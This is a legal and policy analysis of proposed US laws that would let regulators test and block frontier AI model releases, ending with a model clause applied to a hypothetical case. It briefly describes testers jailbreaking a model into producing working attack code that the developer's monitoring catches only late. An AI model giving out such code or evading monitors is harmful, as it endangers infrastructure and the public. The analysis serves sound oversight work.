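*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

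| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what finding | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No official, for a bad result | The ban applies only if the developer doesn't take part in testing | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk, in the July version | Introduced in the House in July 2026; Trahan has since revised it |
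| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | The commerce secretary | The model is unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | The new regulator, by refusing approval | The developer has no approval to release the model | Introduced on December 3, 2026 |
| Talks between Senate leaders | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | The model is unsafe | No published text |
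| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Unpublished |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act draft. In the July version, private firms called independent verification organizations check developers' safety practices. If an organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model, even if it is still in development. Representative Ted Lieu's bipartisan bill would give the Homeland Security Department a similar emergency power, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

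The Senate talks involved Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the negotiators' plan would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Five days later, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders to oppose that kind of trade and demand binding safety standards set by the government.

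None of these proposals is close to becoming law. President Trump remained opposed to regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Bills that don't pass by early January will lapse with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, and Senator Maria Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Her October framework calls for continuous testing under NIST standards but leaves enforcement open, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

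### The drafting choices

#### Which models, and who tests them

A computing threshold such as 10²⁶ operations is easy to check and hard for an official to manipulate to target one company, so it helps rebut a claim of arbitrary treatment. But it goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a new definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The FRONTIER Act would let its new office change the thresholds, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

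Congress could keep the number in the statute and let the agency add models that meet published capability criteria. A court could then see that Congress had chosen what to regulate and left only the details to the agency, which answers the major questions and nondelegation objections.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the other two new bills rely on private verifiers. Government evaluators can use classified information more easily and aren't paid by the developer. Private verifiers also raise a constitutional problem, because Congress can't hand government power to a private body. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running the telecom program because the FCC kept final authority. A private verifier can therefore test a model and recommend a ban, but a government official should decide whether to impose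 it.

#### What counts as failure, and who has to prove it

If a statute banned "unsafe" models, developers would not know clearly enough what to avoid, and officials could object to almost any model. A better definition would cover what testers got the model to do, how serious the harm could be and how much the model adds to what attackers can already get. A judge could then review an order blocking a release against those criteria, and the order would be easier to defend under the First Amendment because it would be tied to a demonstrated danger.

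If officials only compare a model with its rivals, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last without failing, and the danger keeps growing. A capable Chinese open model could also make an American model look harmless. The dispute over Fable 5 showed that the comparison is still worth including, but officials should compare a new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest release.

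Anthropic's draft uses thresholds based on harm instead, and they resemble California's definition of catastrophic risk. A judge would make the decision, which deals with most of the prior restraint problem. But the officials in the ten-day case would probably lose under this draft, because they have working attack code but no known attacker or target and would struggle to show an *imminent* risk of 50 deaths. Neely (2026) warns in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that companies writing their own rules tend to set requirements they can meet.

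Drug law puts the burden of proof on the seller, while *Freedman*, the film censorship case, put it on the censor. An AI statute could divide the burden. The developer would submit the model and its own test results, the agency would have to prove a failure, and the developer would then have to prove that its fix worked. Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If that were the only test, a developer could document reasonable steps and still release a dangerous model.

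#### Deadlines and emergencies

The statute should specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Keeping the model blocked would let an understaffed or hostile agency stop a release by doing nothing, while allowing the release may let a dangerous model through because the agency was overworked. Automatic release is the safer choice in court because *Freedman* requires a prompt decision. It also gives the developer a right that begins on a known date, as Mark and Scher recommend. To stop officials from repeatedly restarting the clock, as Kelsey did, the statute should define a complete submission and allow a restart only if the developer changes the model substantially.

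Mark and Scher expect slow rulemaking to be the biggest obstacle for an approval system. Congress could let the agency update its technical tests immediately and take public comments afterward, as long as the definition of failure stayed in the statute.

The health secretary can immediately suspend approval of a drug that poses an "imminent hazard", but must make the decision personally and promptly offer the company a hearing. An AI law could copy this and make any emergency block expire after a short time. That would answer much of the due process objection to the June export letter.

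Under the SAFE AI Act, the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The secretary could therefore halt models well before the government had written the standards for judging them. Officials would at least have clear authority from Congress, but developers would know little more than they did in June about what made a model too dangerous.

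#### Evidence, appeals and fines

The statute should guarantee the developer a chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence. It should also let a judge examine classified evidence in private, with a summary for the developer. The agency could publish its reasons without the attack code.

Congress should also expressly allow a prompt challenge in court and state the standard of review. Otherwise, the developer may face the same barrier to court review that applies to export orders. In drug cases, an appeals court accepts the FDA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Under a similar rule for AI, courts would respect the testers' expertise but still decide for themselves what the statute means.

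Fines have to be large enough to deter violations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day, which is most of the daily revenue of a developer with annual sales of $500 million but less than 2% for one with sales of $20 billion. The June draft of the Great American AI Act set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A fine of 3% of annual sales, like the EU's, would cost the larger company $600 million. A court should impose the fine, because the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that a company accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties.

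### The argument over mandatory vetting

Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants the law to require every frontier model to pass a safety review before release. It suggests that CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the reviews. Its paper *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) points out that developers can leave the voluntary system at any time, and that the June order against Anthropic followed a tip from another company instead of a systematic evaluation. The paper compares AI with medicines, nuclear technology and cars, although carmakers certify their own vehicles. It objects that the July version of the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model.

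The Cato Institute fears that any vetting agency would punish companies the administration dislikes, which is especially dangerous when people use the product to express themselves. Sexton accepts that a White House could interfere, but he argues that officials already have this power in practice and use it without published standards. Cato similarly thinks the informal system is worse than a formal one. A statute could require written findings and a quick hearing, but a determined official could still spoil one launch with a short emergency order. Limits on repeated orders therefore matter almost as much as the right to sue.

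Large developers could also capture the regulator and use the rules to keep out competitors. Lyons notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb compliance costs more easily than startups can, and that Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. The government could reduce this advantage by paying for the tests and exempting developers that are far from the frontier. Private verifiers that depend on developers' fees may also be reluctant to fail those developers' models. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report each year on the audit industry's independence.

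Sexton admits delay is a drawback, since developers release models every few months and the FDA can take years to act. A fixed deadline limits the delay only if the agency has enough people to test models in time. He puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year.

Lyons also warns that government certification would give the public a false sense of security. Congress could specify that the agency's decision means only that testers had not found a specified failure, and forbid developers to advertise it as proof of safety. Lyons would rely on companies to police themselves and on lawsuits to punish those that don't. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos and OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra support his view. But self-policing fails when a developer launches a model despite a bad result. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and an attacked hospital would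 first have to find out which model its attacker had used.

AI developers have proposed legislation. Besides Anthropic's draft, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June that includes severe-risk evaluations, outside audits and conditions on government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that these requirements depend on testing methods "that do not yet exist". The lack of such methods is a serious problem for any law that needs an overall safety score. Congress could start with failures that testers can already demonstrate, such as working attack code, and add others as the methods improve.

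### A model clause

A short version of the law might read:

1. A developer may not release a covered model until 30 days after it gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation full access for testing. A covered model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or one that meets capability criteria the Center has published.
2. A covered model fails if tests repeatedly show that it provides, or uses without instruction, a working means of causing deaths or serious damage to critical infrastructure, and that it adds substantially to the danger from models already available.
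3. If a model fails, the Secretary of Commerce may prohibit or restrict its release for up to 30 days. The Secretary must first give the developer the evidence and three days to reply, and must choose the narrowest restriction that would deal with the danger.
4. If waiting would risk imminent harm, the Secretary may act at once, but the order ends after seven days unless the Secretary has completed the steps in paragraph 3.
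5. Within three days of any order, the Secretary must ask a federal district court to confirm it, and must prove the failure. Only the court may extend an order beyond 30 days. The court may hear secret evidence in private if the developer gets a summary it can answer.
6. If the developer submits a fix, the Center must retest the model within five days. The order ends if the developer proves that the fix works or the Center misses the deadline.
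7. If the Secretary has issued no order by the end of the 30 days in paragraph 1, the developer may release the model.
8. A court may fine a developer that breaks this law up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

### The clause in the ten-day case

To launch on December 15, the developer would have had to give CAISI its model by November 15. Testers are 20 days into their review when they obtain the attack code on December 5, and they send the evidence to the company that day.

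The engineers have until December 8 to reply, and they raise the same three objections. The testers use the time before the deadline to check them. They find that the jailbreak took experts a week to discover, but a beginner can copy the finished prompt in a minute. Existing models produce only fragments of the code. The company's monitoring catches some of the test accounts, but only after they have received a complete attack.

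If existing models had written the same code, this model would have passed and the launch would go ahead. These results allow the secretary to act, and on December 10 she signs an order barring the developer from offering the model's advanced cyber functions to customers whose identity it hasn't checked. A ban on the whole model would be harder to defend, because switching off those functions stops the attack in every retest.

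The government files its request for confirmation on December 11. The developer asks the judge to suspend the order, and she hears from the testers in a closed courtroom on December 14. The two sides no longer have to argue about whether using a model is an export, so they spend the hearing on the evidence, especially how much the model adds to what attackers already have.

If the judge leaves the order in place, the developer can launch on December 15 with those functions switched off for unverified customers. If it submits a stronger filter on December 18, CAISI has until December 23 to retest it, and if the filter passes, the order ends that day. If the developer does nothing, the order expires on January 9 unless the judge extends it.
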